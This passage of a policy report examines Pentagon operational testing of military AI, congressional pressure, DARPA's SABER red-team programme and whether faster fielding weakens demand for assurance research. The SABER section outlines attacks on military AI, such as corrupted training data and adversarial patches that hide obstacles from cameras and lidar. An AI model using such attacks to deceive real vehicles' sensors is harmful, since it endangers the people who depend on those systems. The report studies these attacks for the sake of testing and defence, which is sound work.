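Congress has objected, with limited effect so far. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which members of both armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. The 2027 budget request would cut the operational testing account by a further two-thirds.

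The letter also criticized the Pentagon for not yet acting on any of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO report. According to GAO, the Pentagon had fully agreed with seven of them. GAO wanted the military to involve testers earlier and test repeatedly as a weapon is developed. These changes would particularly help with AI, whose software may change many times before a weapon enters service.

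### SABER and military red teams

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is trying to create better testers. According to DARPA, researchers have mostly tested attacks such as corrupted training data and misleading patches in simulations or controlled conditions, so nobody knows how well the attacks would work on a battlefield. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess the AI systems the military already uses.

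SABER is therefore building a model red team, with its own tools and techniques, to attack military AI in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two test vehicles. One is a self-driving off-road vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The other is a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA plans to vary how much the attackers know about each vehicle, and expects them to consider several sensors at once.

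A laboratory test of a vehicle's camera alone can give a quite different result from an attack on all its sensors. Suppose a patch hides an obstacle from the camera 80% of the time, another trick hides it from the lidar 10% of the time, independently, and the vehicle stops if either sensor reports an obstacle. To make the vehicle drive into the obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors, which works 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the time. To make it stop for an obstacle that isn't there, fooling one sensor is enough, which works 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 82% of the time if the same rates apply.

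SABER is due to last about two years in four stages, according to AFCEA, a military technology association. DARPA appears to have published no results. DARPA doesn't usually run permanent test teams, so another organisation will have to pay for red teams like SABER's and have the authority to act on what they find. The operational test office would be a natural choice, but it may not have enough staff.

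### Does faster fielding help or hurt?

One view of these changes is that weaker testing requirements remove the customer for assurance research. Suppose a verification tool would cost a drone programme $3 million. Without it, there is a 50% chance that an independent tester will find the evidence inadequate and force $20 million of extra work. The tool would save an expected $10 million, so the programme's manager buys it. Now suppose the manager sees only a 14% chance, or about 15 in 110, that the test office will oversee the programme. The expected saving falls to $1.4 million, less than the tool costs.

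The opposite view is that the Pentagon needs assurance more when it fields systems faster. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the project will develop a way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. If a drone's software changes every two weeks, engineers would need about 214 flights a day to test each version 3,000 times. A tool that rechecks a proof overnight would be far more useful to them than to engineers who update their software once a year.

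The plans for the command may change, because Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in Congress in December. But the pressure for speed doesn't depend on the command.

Both views are partly right. Faster fielding increases the need for evidence, but research only reaches systems in use if somebody pays for it. In the example, the tool might also prevent a 10% chance of a $50 million accident, which would make it worth buying even without an independent tester. But the manager pays for the tool now, and somebody else may be responsible for the drones when one crashes. Independent testers partly correct this by making the manager face the risk earlier.

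The effect probably differs between kinds of research. Tools that save developers time can spread without a strong test office, and the Reaper plan suggests that fear of hackers creates some demand of its own. Research is more vulnerable if its main product is evidence for an outside tester, such as an estimate of how often a drone will fail in unfamiliar streets. SABER's methods could also go unused, since a project team has little reason to invite attackers who might delay its system.

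A shortage of customers in 2026 is still a poor reason for DARPA to stop funding this research. HACMS began 13 years before the Air Force's Reaper plan, and testing rules can change several times in 13 years. If DARPA waits until testers ask for better evidence about learned systems, the methods for producing it may not be ready until long after the drones are in use.
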